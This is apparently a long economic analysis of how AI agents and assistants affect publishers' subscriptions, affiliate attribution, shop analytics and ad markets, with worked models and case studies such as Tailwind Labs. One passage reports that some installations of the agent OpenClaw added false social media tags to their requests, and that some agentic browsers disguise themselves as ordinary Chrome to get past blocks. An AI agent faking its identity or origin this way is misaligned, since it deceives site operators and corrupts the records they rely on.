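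Search still brings in a substantial share of new subscriptions. Piano's figures imply that search visitors made up about a third of the audience in January 2025 and a quarter in December. Direct visitors, who arrive without a recorded source, overtook them during the year and were worth about 1.6 times as much each. When the two groups were equal in size, search would have produced about 38% of their combined new subscription revenue. The share of subscribers who first found a site through search may well be higher, since some of them subscribe when they later return directly.

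Piano's clients received more visitors from Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google picks for each user. But Mather Economics, a consultancy that tracks hundreds of news organisations, told Digiday that search visitors subscribe at roughly three times the rate of Discover visitors. A site that replaced its search visitors with an equal number of Discover visitors would therefore lose about two thirds of the subscriptions it had been getting from search.

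Links from AI services bring in good customers, but very few of them. In Piano's data, AI tools produced 0.23% of conversions in December 2025, and each visitor they sent was worth more than four times as much as one from search. Jaime Schultheis of the data company Bombora told The Media Copilot that these visitors convert much better than search visitors.

The 36% fall in search traffic can't all be due to AI. It is nearly twice the 19% loss of clicks across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and it includes the effects of every other change in how people found these sites. Media executives still expect search referrals to fall by another 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. If the lost visitors were also worth 45% of the average visitor, new subscription revenue from search would fall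 by about 19%. The loss could be larger, because many of the least valuable visitors have already gone.

### Why income falls later

Suppose a subscriber to the hypothetical site pays $10 a month and has a 10% chance of cancelling each month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $100. The 10% rate is realistic, since Belyus's figures for monthly subscribers imply about the same.

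With 200 new subscribers a month, the site settles at 2,000 subscribers, because 200 also leave each month. If new subscribers fall to 140 a month, the total after t months is

1,400 + 600 × 0.9^t

| Months after the fall | Subscribers | Monthly income | Fall in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | $20,000 | 0% |
| 3 | 1,837 | $18,370 | 8% |
| 6 | 1,719 | $17,190 | 14% |
| 12 | 1,569 | $15,690 | 22% |
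| 24 | 1,448 | $14,480 | 28% |

Advertising income would fall by the full 30% in the first month. Annual subscriptions delay the effect even more. In Belyus's data, an average of about 3% of annual subscribers left each month, and at that rate subscription income would be only 9% lower after a year.

Publishers can hide the problem for longer by raising prices. According to Mather Economics, the median digital publisher's subscriber count has been flat while its subscription revenue has grown by about 35%. Most of that growth must have come from charging each subscriber more, and publishers can't keep raising prices indefinitely.

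British figures for early 2026 are consistent with such a delay. Tobitt (2026), in *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*, reports that total digital revenue at 13 publishers fell by 4.55% in the first quarter, while subscription revenue rose by 0.63%. The model predicts that advertising would suffer first, but display advertising rose by 5.06%. The trade association behind the survey credits deals that publishers sold directly. The sample is small, and 62% of the publishers reported growth, so a few badly hit companies probably caused the overall fall.

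### When an agent uses its owner's subscription

A subscriber may let an agent log in and read for them. The publisher still receives the fee, which is most of the money. If the subscriber used to open 40 pages a month on the hypothetical site, the lost advertising is worth

40 pages × 3 impressions × $4 ÷ 1,000 = $0.48

The publisher could lose much more from a weaker subscriber habit than from lost advertising. If the subscriber's chance of cancelling rises from 10% to 12% a month, the expected total payment falls from $100 to about $83. That $17 loss is more than three times the advertising income lost over ten months.

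The publisher also loses reliable evidence of whether the subscriber uses the site. Industry Today's *Subscription Performance Benchmark Report Reveals Gaps* classes more than 40% of subscribers on the average site as "sleepers", meaning they haven't visited in 30 days. A publisher can email sleepers to tempt them back before they cancel. But if it filters out agent visits, a satisfied subscriber who reads through an agent looks like a sleeper. If it fails to recognise the agent, a subscriber who has lost interest in the newspaper may look like a devoted reader because the agent still visits.

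An agent could also make people more likely to renew. Someone too busy to open the newspaper might keep subscribing if an agent turned it into a good daily briefing. This seems most plausible for specialist publications whose facts are hard to find elsewhere. But if the briefing mixes ten sources without naming them, the subscriber has less reason to keep paying for any one of them.

### Tailwind CSS

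Tailwind CSS is free software that programmers use to style web pages. Tailwind Labs, the company behind it, made much of its money by selling ready-made page designs and components for a one-time fee of $299. It advertised them on the pages that explain how to use the free software. Programmers now often ask an AI assistant instead of opening those pages, and the assistant can also produce a page design.

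On 6 January 2026 Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers. Its co-founder, Adam Wathan, explained why the next day in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). Visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. He said customers discovered the paid products only through the documentation. The layoffs left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*.

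Wathan declined a proposal to make Tailwind's documentation easier for AI systems to read because he expected it to reduce visits even further (Gooding, 2026, *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*). The change would have helped many users but given them even less reason to visit the pages that brought in Tailwind's revenue.

The fall in visits explains only part of the fall in revenue. If visits fell to 60% of their earlier level and revenue to 20%, revenue per visit fell to a third:

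0.60 × 0.33 = 0.20

In Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan describes two compounding problems: fewer people discover the paid designs, and those who do can ask an AI tool to make something similar. AI therefore probably reduced both visits and revenue per visit.

But Wathan says AI isn't necessarily "the whole story". In Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, he says programmers were still discovering Tailwind in early 2023, but by 2026 almost all of them had heard of it. New customers matter a lot when each one pays only once. Free competitors had also appeared. Revenue peaked in early 2023, before many programmers could rely on AI to design a page, so these other causes probably explain more of the early decline. AI is the best explanation for why visits to Tailwind's documentation fell while use of the software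 grew, but nobody can say precisely how much of the 80% decline it caused.

Tailwind Labs' customers paid once, so it had no subscribers whose continuing payments would have delayed the loss of revenue. Revenue fell by around $15,000 a month, slowly enough that Wathan kept thinking it had levelled off, until a forecast showed that within about six months the company would be unable to pay its staff. He doubts that subscriptions would have saved the company, since customers who preferred AI would have cancelled.

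Sponsors responded within two days. Vercel, Google AI Studio, Lovable and Gumroad were among the companies that announced support on 8 January, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. The top sponsorship level cost $5,000 a month. Sponsorship soon covered the company's expenses, but Wathan worried that sponsors would cut it first in hard times. He noted that it had been good publicity for them.

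In September 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify acquired Tailwind Labs, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*. Programmers were by then installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week, and the software found a secure owner because a large company depended on it. Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the software would remain free but that the company would stop accepting new customers for its paid products. These were designs it had sold through its documentation.

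### Publishers whose subscriptions have held up

Some large publishers have gained many subscribers while search traffic has fallen. PPC Land's *AI search upends publishers* reports the following numbers from an annual survey by the trade associations FIPP and WAN-IFRA. The changes are relative to the previous edition, in September 2024.

| Publisher | Digital subscribers | Change |
|---|---|---|
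| New York Times Company | 12.21 million | +19.7% |
| Dow Jones | 6.01 million | +15.0% |
| Financial Times | 1.35 million | +12.5% |
| The Guardian (including members) | 1.30 million | +30% |
| Washington Post | 2.00 million | −20% |
| USA Today Co | 1.59 million | −21.6% |
| Lee Enterprises | 0.61 million | −18.6% |

The publishers that are growing give readers reasons to return that don't depend on search. At least half of the New York Times's subscribers pay for more than one product, such as news, games and recipes. Someone who enjoys a daily word puzzle is unlikely to ask an agent to solve it. The Guardian asks regular readers for money without a paywall, so a strict article limit isn't essential. Ed Hyatt, who runs search strategy for the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, described the goal as bringing people "into our ecosystem" (Guaglione, 2025, *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing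 for 'Google zero'*).

Publishers can gain subscribers even as their traffic falls. Digiday reports that visits to the New York Times fell 9.4% over twelve months and visits to Bloomberg fell 6.2%, while both gained subscribers.

Bundles also seem to reduce cancellations. The Norwegian publisher Amedia sells a bundle of 127 local newspapers and sports streaming that has a cancellation rate of 0.7%, compared with 16.4% for subscriptions to a single title. But the most committed readers may be the ones who choose the bundle, so Amedia can't expect everyone it moves to the bundle to become that loyal.

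Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that direct visits and links within a site have made up for some of the search traffic news publishers lost, and that email and apps bring in a growing share of traffic. In Piano's data, the share of visitors who came directly grew by 30% in 2025 while the total audience shrank by 9%, so the number of direct visitors rose by about 18% (1.30 × 0.91 ≈ 1.18).

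In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues almost the opposite, that direct visits to publishers have been falling for some time and that AI isn't the root cause. Piano's clients may be doing better because they sell subscriptions and work hard to bring readers back. "Direct" visits also include people who tap a link in a friend's message, and probably some who come from AI apps that don't identify themselves, so the 18% doesn't only reflect new habits.

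The successful publishers are also hard to copy. A famous newspaper attracts people who type in its address and would have subscribed anyway, so a small local paper that launches an app won't get the same results as the New York Times. Mather Economics found that subscriber numbers grew by 77% at the top tenth of publishers but were flat at the median publisher. Small sites lost 60% of their search referrals over two years, compared with 47% for medium-sized ones. Not every decline has to do with search, though. The Washington Post's followed turmoil over its editorial direction.

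Smaller publishers can at least ask readers to register sooner. Guaglione (2026), in *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls*, reported in October that the technology site The Verge would make some visitors create a free account before reading anything. The Verge hoped to learn more about people who come from sources that bring many visitors but few subscribers. If agents cause each reader to visit a site less often, it makes sense to ask on the first visit, though this will drive some people away. On the hypothetical site, one extra subscriber would make up for about 8,000 one-page readers who leave at the wall, as long as none of them would have subscribed later.

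## Can an agent's visit be credited with a later purchase?

An agent's visit usually can't be credited with a later purchase. A shop records its sales, and a website can sometimes recognise an agent reading its pages, but there is rarely a record connecting the two. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether the person would have bought the product anyway.

### How shops credit human visits

When someone follows a link, the browser normally sends the new site the address of the page the link was on, called the referrer. The link can also carry a tag, a few extra characters in the address that identify a publisher or an advertising campaign. The shop can then store a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser a week later. Affiliate commission depends on these steps. The tag identifies the publisher, and the shop pays that publisher if the reader buys before the cookie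 expires.

People often follow several links before buying. A reader might click a link in a review on Monday, an ad on Wednesday and a search result on Friday, then buy, so the shop also needs a rule for dividing the credit among them.

| Rule | Review | Ad | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last click | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| First click | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-touch, equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

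*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) reports that last click remains the industry standard, even though it undervalues the places where people first discover a product. All three rules in the table assign credit for a sale to clicks, but none measures whether the sale would have happened anyway.

An advertiser can measure what an ad caused by withholding it from a random group. If 300 of 10,000 people shown the ad buy, and 250 of 10,000 people not shown it buy, the ad caused about 50 purchases, regardless of how many of the 300 clicked on it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis published a well-known test of this kind in 2015. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name, nearly everyone who would have clicked on them reached the site through the ordinary search results instead. A last-click report would have credited those ads with many sales.

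### A dozen reviews and no commission

Suppose Ben asks an assistant for a quiet coffee grinder under $150. The assistant reads a dozen reviews and recommends one model. Ben types the maker's name into his browser and buys the grinder from the maker's site.

Each review has an affiliate link, but neither Ben nor the assistant clicked one. Ben's browser therefore has no reviewer's cookie, and the maker's site records a direct visit. The reviewers' logs may show a dozen requests from a retrieval bot, with nothing to identify Ben or the grinder he chose. The maker pays no commission, although the reviews may have led Ben to buy its grinder.

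Attribution fails at a different point if the assistant also places the order. It can send the order through an interface the shop provides for agents, without opening the shop's pages. The scripts that read tags and cookies then never run, so the shop has an order with no visit attached. The failure that occurs when the person places the order is probably still more common. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

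Something like Ben's case has already happened. Pachal (2026), in *AI shopping assistants are cutting reviewers out of the sale*, tested Muse, an assistant that Meta introduced in September. Muse used reviewers' research but sent the sale to stores that don't pay those reviewers. Many of the pages that assistants rely on were written to earn commission. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports on a study of 106,758 citations in AI shopping answers, in which 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties. The study's author sells article placements and so has an interest in showing that such pages matter.

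Owen (2026), in *Affiliate publishers are trying to put a price on AI influence*, describes the same problem for affiliate publishers generally, whose content can sway a purchase without producing the click that earns the commission. EMARKETER's *Marketers can see AI's influence on purchases* (2026) reports that some marketers know a partner is helping people discover their products through AI, but their systems have no way to pay the partner for it.

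### How often the link is missing

The best evidence on people like Ben comes from Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*. They work for Scrunch AI, which helps brands appear in AI answers. They used a panel of volunteers who let a company record their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, and looked at what people did after an answer named one of twenty large retailers.

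People were much more likely to look at a product after an answer recommended it. Among those who hadn't visited the store in the past week, 2.07% opened the product's page within a day of the answer, compared with 0.02% for the same people in earlier weeks.

Most visits to a store in the day after an assistant's recommendation left no trace of the assistant. Of every 100 visits, 11 came through the assistant's link and 54 followed a web search. Some of the 100 would have happened anyway, but even among the extra visits the recommendation caused, 81% showed no sign of the link. When a search came just before the first visit, it named the recommended product 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. The store would credit the search engine with the visits that followed a search.

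Iannelli and Ai checked whether the answers caused the store visits. A shopper who asks about grinders may already be about to buy one, and people who chat with an assistant may be spending more time online that day. They therefore compared each answer with a moment when the same person was equally active but had received no such answer. Visits to the store didn't rise around these comparison moments. On days when people opened a product page at the named store, 44% viewed a product from their own answer, while 1.5% viewed one from a similar answer given to somebody else.

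These checks make it unlikely that coincidence explains most of the increase, but some people may have already settled on a product before asking. The study recorded visits, not purchases, so it doesn't show how much the recommendations increased sales.

Among first arrivals after a recommendation, 27% of people who hadn't visited the store in the past week came through the link, compared with 12% of those who had. A referral report, which counts only arrivals through the link, therefore overstates the share of people who hadn't visited recently among those an assistant influences.

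Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches led to a referral. They counted a visit only if the browser sent a referrer naming the service. This leaves out anyone who reads an answer and then types in the shop's address, as Ben did, so 5.4% is a minimum for how often ChatGPT leads to a visit.

### Why the totals can't separate influence from coincidence

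Suppose a shop could recognise every agent, and counted 10,000 agent visits and 300 later purchases of the products on those pages. The purchases can be written as

D = b + qN

where D is the number of purchases, b the number that would have happened anyway, N the number of agent visits and q the average number of purchases each visit causes. The shop knows D and N, but many pairs of b and q fit them equally well.

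| Influence per agent visit (q) | Purchases caused by agents (qN) | Purchases that would have happened anyway (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 |
| 3% | 300 | 0 |

Agents produce none of the shop's sales in the first row and all of them in the last. q could even be negative, if agents talk people out of buying. Economists call this an identification problem. A bigger sample doesn't help, because 3,000 purchases after 100,000 agent visits would leave the same range of answers.

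Comparing two months can reveal q only if b is the same in both. Suppose agent visits rise from 10,000 in November to 20,000 in December, and purchases rise from 300 to 500. If b is constant, each extra visit causes 0.02 purchases, so q = 2% and b = 100. But in December people buy more presents and also ask assistants for more ideas, so b might have risen from 300 to 500 while q was zero in both months.

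The number of agent visits is a poor guide to how many shoppers those visits influenced, partly because assistants reuse stored pages. Visits and click-throughs can also move in opposite directions. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT fetched 6% fewer pages for its users in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, while 17% more people clicked through from it.

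### Blocking agents at random

The shop could separate b from q with an experiment that blocks agents from a random half of its product pages for a month. Suppose each half would normally receive 5,000 agent visits and an equal share of the purchases that don't depend on agents.

| | Purchases if b = 300 and q = 0 | Purchases if b = 100 and q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Open half | 150 | 50 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 150 |
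| Blocked half | 150 | 50 |

The two explanations now predict different results. Because the shop chose the pages at random, a busy December would affect both halves about equally. Dividing the difference between the halves by 5,000 gives q.

Several things could spoil this test:

- Agents blocked from one grinder's page may recommend another grinder from an open page. Suppose people would make 300 purchases from the shop regardless, and agents only steer them, so that the open half sells 200 and the blocked half 100. The test would then give q = 2%, although blocking every page would cost the shop nothing. It would be safer to block whole categories, such as all grinders but no kettles.
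- Agents may get the blocked information elsewhere, from a stored copy or another shop's page. Some agentic browsers also look like an ordinary copy of Chrome and get past the block. The test would then make q look too small.
- A crude block may also stop search engine crawlers. The blocked pages would lose human visitors too, and the test would blame the loss on the missing agents.
- The difference may be too small to see. With 150 purchases expected in each half, chance alone would often produce a gap of 17 and occasionally one of 35, which corresponds to a q of 0.7%.

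The last problem may be the hardest to fix. Iannelli and Ai found about two extra visits to the named product per 100 answers. If 3% of those visits ended in a purchase, q would be about 0.06%. That is less than a tenth of what this test could reliably detect, so the shop would need more than 100 times as much traffic to detect it. The comparison is rough because an answer isn't the same as an agent's page request, but it suggests that only very large shops could get a clear result.

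A reviewer can block agents from half of its reviews, but the sales that follow from them happen at shops whose records it can't see. It would also need a manufacturer or retailer to share order records.

Iannelli and Ai propose a different test, in which an assistant chooses at random which of several suitable products to recommend. This avoids most of the problems with blocking, because the assistant's operator knows who received which recommendation. But only the operator can run the test, and the operator would still need order data from the shops to count purchases.

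### Dividing the credit among several sources

Even if an experiment showed that the reviews Ben's assistant read had caused a sale, someone would still have to decide how much to pay each reviewer. One answer is the Shapley value, a method from game theory in which each participant receives the average amount it adds across every order in which the participants could have arrived.

Take three sources. Reviews A and B duplicate each other, since both test the same grinder and recommend it. Article C explains which grinders work with Ben's espresso machine but doesn't recommend any. An assistant that reads different combinations of them produces the following expected earnings:

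- A alone, B alone, or A and B together: $6
- C alone: $0
- A and C, B and C, or all three: $12

A, B and C can arrive in six possible orders. In the first row below, A arrives first and adds $6, B adds nothing, and C raises the total to $12.

| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| A, C, B | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $6 | $6 |
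| B, C, A | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| C, A, B | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $12 | $0 |
| Average | $4 | $4 | $4 |

Each source is due $4. A simpler rule could easily give C nothing, even though the sources would have earned only $6 without C. If the assistant's answer cites only A and B, dividing the $12 by citations splits it between those two. If Ben clicks a link in A before buying, last-click attribution gives A the full $12.

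The Shapley value also has the drawback of paying for copies. If B didn't exist, A would be due $9 and C $3. B's arrival adds nothing to the total, but B collects $4 and A loses $5. If B then posted its review a second time under another name, its two copies together would collect $5. A payment scheme based on this method would need to detect duplicates, or it would reward people for making them.

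*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges that the method also does not account for the cost of creating content. If A spent a month testing grinders and B rewrote A's conclusions in ten minutes, each still receives $4.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of sources. Three sources have seven possible combinations, while the dozen reviews that Ben's assistant read have 4,095. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) presents a faster method for AI search. It matched the accuracy of earlier methods on three sets of test questions with as little as a ninth of the computing resources. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* saves time by grouping similar documents.

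Both methods score how much each source contributes to an AI system's answer. The dollar amounts in the example are much harder to obtain, because they depend on what Ben would have bought if his assistant had read only A, or only B and C. This is the identification problem again, and it arises for every combination of sources. Paying sources for their contributions to answers is therefore more practical than paying them for their contributions to sales. A toll, which charges for access to a page, avoids the need to divide credit among sources.

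Publishers would settle for better information in the meantime. Jaime Schultheis of Bombora told The Media Copilot that AI companies could report how often they cite a publisher and what further research its content leads to. In her "dream scenario", they would also report whether that content led to a purchase. ProRata, a company that tracks which sources contribute to an AI answer, already produces some of this information.

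### How well visitors from AI assistants convert

Visitors who click an assistant's link are easy to track, so most published evidence is about them. The most favourable evidence comes from Adobe, whose analytics software many large American retailers use. The table combines Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) with earlier Adobe figures reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026) and Sugue (2026), in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*. Each percentage compares visitors from AI services with all other visitors.

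| Period | Conversion rate | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 9% lower | not reported |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher | 35% higher |
| July 2026 | 60% higher | 53% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher | 83% higher |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher | 103% higher |

Kaiser and Schulze found a much less favourable result in data from 973 online shops. In the six months to August 2025, about 1.07% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, compared with 1.54% of all visits. After allowing for differences between shops, devices and months, they found that visitors from organic search were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from affiliate links were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media ads were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT.

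The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Kaiser and Schulze's data ends at almost the same time as Adobe's last unfavourable month, and both sources show AI visitors converting worse than average until then. Kaiser and Schulze also found that the conversion rate from ChatGPT was rising, and their models predicted that it would slowly approach the rate for organic search over the following year. If Adobe is right, the rate improved much faster than predicted.

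Adobe also compares AI traffic with a weaker group, because its "non-AI" traffic includes social media, which did very badly in Kaiser and Schulze's data. Adobe's announcement describes no adjustment for shop or device. More than 200 of the 2,000 largest online retailers use Adobe for web analytics, according to Digital Commerce 360, so its results may not apply to small shops. Adobe refused to disclose the conversion rates behind its percentages, according to Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds* (2026). A rate 60% higher could mean 8% instead of 5%, or 0.8% instead of 0.5%.

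Results vary by product too. Kaiser and Schulze found that for complex categories such as vehicles and finance, visitors from ChatGPT converted better than those from organic search, email or direct visits. Adobe's *Q3 2026 AI sourced traffic insights* (2026) found that in travel, visitors from AI sources still converted less well than others, though the gap had narrowed.

Some smaller industry studies listed by Kaiser and Schulze found much higher conversion rates for AI visitors than for visitors from organic search. ThoughtMetric found rates of 6.7% and 3.9% across 100 websites. Seer Interactive found 15.9% and 1.8%, but it studied only one site, and sites with unusual results are more likely to become published case studies.

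All of these studies have a selection problem, because people choose whether to click. Suppose 100 people used to visit a shop's site while comparing grinders, and five bought one. Now an assistant compares the grinders for them. Sixty decide from its answer that they don't want anything from this shop. The other 40 click through, and four of them buy. The conversion rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but the shop has lost a sale. A high conversion rate may only mean that people who are still browsing no longer click through.

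Selection can also make AI visitors look worse than they are. If someone clicks an assistant's link on Monday, then searches for the shop on Friday and buys, last-click attribution records a failed AI visit and a successful search visit. Kaiser and Schulze acknowledge that this understates ChatGPT's contribution. The same rule favors affiliate links, since some belong to coupon sites that people open just before paying.

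These conversion rates can still help a publisher or shop decide what a click is worth. One of the 12 publishers on Bombora's advisory committee already charges advertisers a higher CPM for visitors from AI services. But the rates are little use for understanding the larger group of people who read an AI answer and arrive some other way.

### Agents in a site's own statistics

Agents can distort the reports of website analytics software, which was built to describe people. For example, an agent that opens ten product pages in a few seconds looks like an unusually interested shopper. Seer Interactive (2026) warns that agents can inflate engagement, lower the bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave after one page) and change the average visit length.

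Agents that browse without buying can also lower a shop's recorded conversion rate. If 10,000 people visit and 300 buy, the rate is 3%. If 2,000 agents then compare prices without buying, the recorded rate falls to 2.5%, even though people are buying as often as before. A manager who had just redesigned the checkout might blame the new design and undo it. A shop testing two designs against each other can also draw the wrong conclusion if more agents happen to land on one of them.

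According to HUMAN Security data reported by PPC Land, 77% of the pages that agents opened in 2025 were product and search pages, 8.82% were account pages and 2.31% were checkout pages. This suggests that agents distort figures for product views more than figures for completed orders. Agents also worked inside their users' accounts, where a shop would normally assume that the visitor was the customer.

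Some distortion is deliberate. HUMAN Security found that some installations of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, added false social media tags to their requests. A shop that trusted the tags would credit a social media campaign with visitors who didn't exist, and might spend more on it.

Removing every visit that looks automated would leave some purchases with no visible source, because some agents buy things. It is better to report human and agent visits separately and check both against the order records, which are much harder to distort because somebody has to pay for each order.

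### What signed identities and agent checkouts would reveal

Web Bot Auth, a system that Cloudflare supports, lets an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic signature instead of a user-agent string, which is easy to fake. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website uses the public key to check the signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does a similar job for shopping agents.

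A signature would let a site reliably count an AI company's visits and separate them from human traffic. This would help the shop measure N in the equation above and enforce a random block more accurately. But while a signature identifies the company behind the agent, it doesn't by itself reveal what the user asked for or which other sites the agent read. Operators who want their agents to look human can also leave their visits unsigned.

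Agent checkouts record the purchase itself. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the network of shops served by Forter, a fraud prevention company, describes two ways for an agent to buy. ChatGPT and Google's agent use commerce protocols, through which shops give them direct access to the checkout. Muse, Grok and some others open the shops' pages, fill in the forms and pay, much as a person would.

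When an agent orders through a protocol, the shop can see which agent placed the order and what it bought. This is more informative than Ben's purchase, which looked like a direct visit. But in the week of 23 November 2026, only 20% of agent orders on Forter's network used a protocol, down from 85% in the week of 7 September. Muse, an agent Forter first detected between those weeks, now places 53% of agent orders and uses the shops' own pages.

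| Record | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed page request | Which company's agent read the page | The user's task, other pages read, any purchase |
| Order through a protocol | Which agent bought what, and for how much | Which reviews influenced the choice |
| AI company's own log | The question, the sources read and the answer | Purchases the user made elsewhere |
| All three combined | The path from review to purchase | Whether the user would have bought it anyway |

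Forter distinguishes between purchases an agent placed, purchases a person made after clicking an assistant's link, and purchases AI only influenced. A shop can count the first two from its records but has to estimate the third. Agent orders averaged $218 during the 2026 holiday season, compared with $98 for direct purchases. This doesn't show that agents increase spending, because people may use them for more expensive purchases such as travel, where agent orders averaged $509.

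A reviewer could get paid if its affiliate tag survived until checkout. Riemer (2026), in *Does The Affiliate Model Survive Checkout Inside AI Mode And Gemini?*, argues that affiliate links still help protect commissions as more purchases happen inside Google's AI products. But the tag survives only if the agent buys through the reviewer's link. If an agent read twelve reviews and bought through one link, only that reviewer would earn a commission, as with last-click attribution.

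The companies involved may not want to combine their records. TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026) reports that brands want sales to happen on their own sites so that they can keep the customer data. An AI company's log also records in detail what its users want and read, and many users wouldn't want a shop or a reviewer to see that. The companies could share totals, such as the number of sales that followed answers based on a particular review, without revealing who bought what. If the AI company also randomly varied which reviews its assistant could read, those totals would show how many sales each review caused.

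## Could agent traffic make the advertising market fail?

Agents can cost websites a lot of advertising income, but the market is unlikely to fail merely because advertisers can't tell agents from people. In *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, Hasan (2025) argues that it could, comparing agents' visits to bad used cars that buyers can't distinguish from good ones.

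### Akerlof's used cars

In American slang, a lemon is a car that turns out to be bad after someone has bought it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how lemons can drive good cars off the market. Owners learn from experience whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the quality of the average car and is too low for a good one, so owners of good cars keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so the price falls and owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

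In Akerlof's numerical example, this continues until nobody trades, even though buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Put into dollars, the cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. At a price of $2,000 every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only $1,500 to a buyer. At $1,500 the owners of the best quarter of the cars won't sell, and the average remaining car is worth $1,125 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, so buyers won't pay p.

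This happens only if sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof notes that when both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, trade continues and the price reflects the expected quality.

### The attention lemons model

Hasan sets total web traffic to 1. Agents generate a share a of it and people generate the rest. Advertisers value an impression on a person at v and an impression on an agent at nothing. They know a, but not which impressions came from agents, so competition pushes the price of every impression to the average value:

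p = v(1 − a)

If human impressions are worth $4 per thousand and agents generate 30% of traffic, the price of a thousand mixed impressions is $2.80. Advertisers pay $1.20 too little for each thousand human impressions and $2.80 too much for each thousand agent impressions. These errors cancel out (0.7 × $1.20 = 0.3 × $2.80), so advertisers break even and publishers bear the loss.

The share of agents depends on how many users choose to delegate to them. Delegating gives each user a benefit Δu and has a private cost c, which differs from person to person. Users delegate when Δu is greater than c, so the share who delegate is F(Δu), where F(x) is the share of users whose cost is below x. Users don't take the publisher's lost advertising into account when they decide.

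To find the best share for society, Hasan adds up the users' net benefit, the publishers' income and the AI companies' profit, which is m per delegation. One more delegation gains Δu − c for the user and m for the AI company, and loses v for publishers. It is worthwhile if c is below Δu − v + m, so the best share is

a* = F(Δu − v + m)

Too many people delegate only if publishers lose more from each delegation (v) than AI companies earn from it (m). If v is less than m, too few people delegate. Hasan claims in the main theorem that too many people delegate whenever v is positive, but the proof works only when v exceeds m.

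Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with Δu = 0.6, v = 0.5 and m = 0.2. Then 60% of people delegate, but the best share is 30% (0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2).

| Share who delegate | Users' net benefit | Publishers' income | AI companies' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.135 | 0.350 | 0.060 | 0.545 |
| 60% | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.500 |

With these numbers, society gains nothing overall from agents when people delegate as much as they like. Users and AI companies gain 0.3 between them, and publishers lose 0.3.

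On the hypothetical site, a human visit brings in 2.4 cents of advertising, so delegation is excessive there if an AI company makes less than 2.4 cents of profit when an agent visits instead. That is plausible for now, given how much Perplexity says it spends on sending its assistant to a page. But the model counts every dollar of advertising as a benefit to society. Some advertising only moves customers between similar brands, so society may lose less than v when a person stops seeing it. The model also leaves out what readers lose if a site closes, which understates the loss to society.

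Hasan accepts that some agents, such as shopping bots, may be looking to buy something, which would change the results. If an impression on an agent is worth 0.1 instead of nothing, each delegation costs publishers only 0.4, and the best share in the example rises to 40%. An impression on an agent choosing a product in an online store could be worth more than one on a person, and delegation would then increase advertising income.

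### The fee, the toll and the tipping point

Hasan proposes a fee of v − m for each delegation. This is a Pigouvian charge, which makes people pay for the harm their choices do to others. In the example the fee is 0.3, so only people with a cost below 0.3 still delegate, which brings the share who delegate to the best level, 30%. A government could collect the fee as a tax, or publishers could jointly demand it from AI companies, which would pass it on to users.

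The fee would raise 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Even if publishers received all of it, they would have 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44, still less than the 0.5 they earned before agents arrived. Whoever set the fee would also have to know v and m, and v differs greatly between, say, a page about mortgages and a page of poems.

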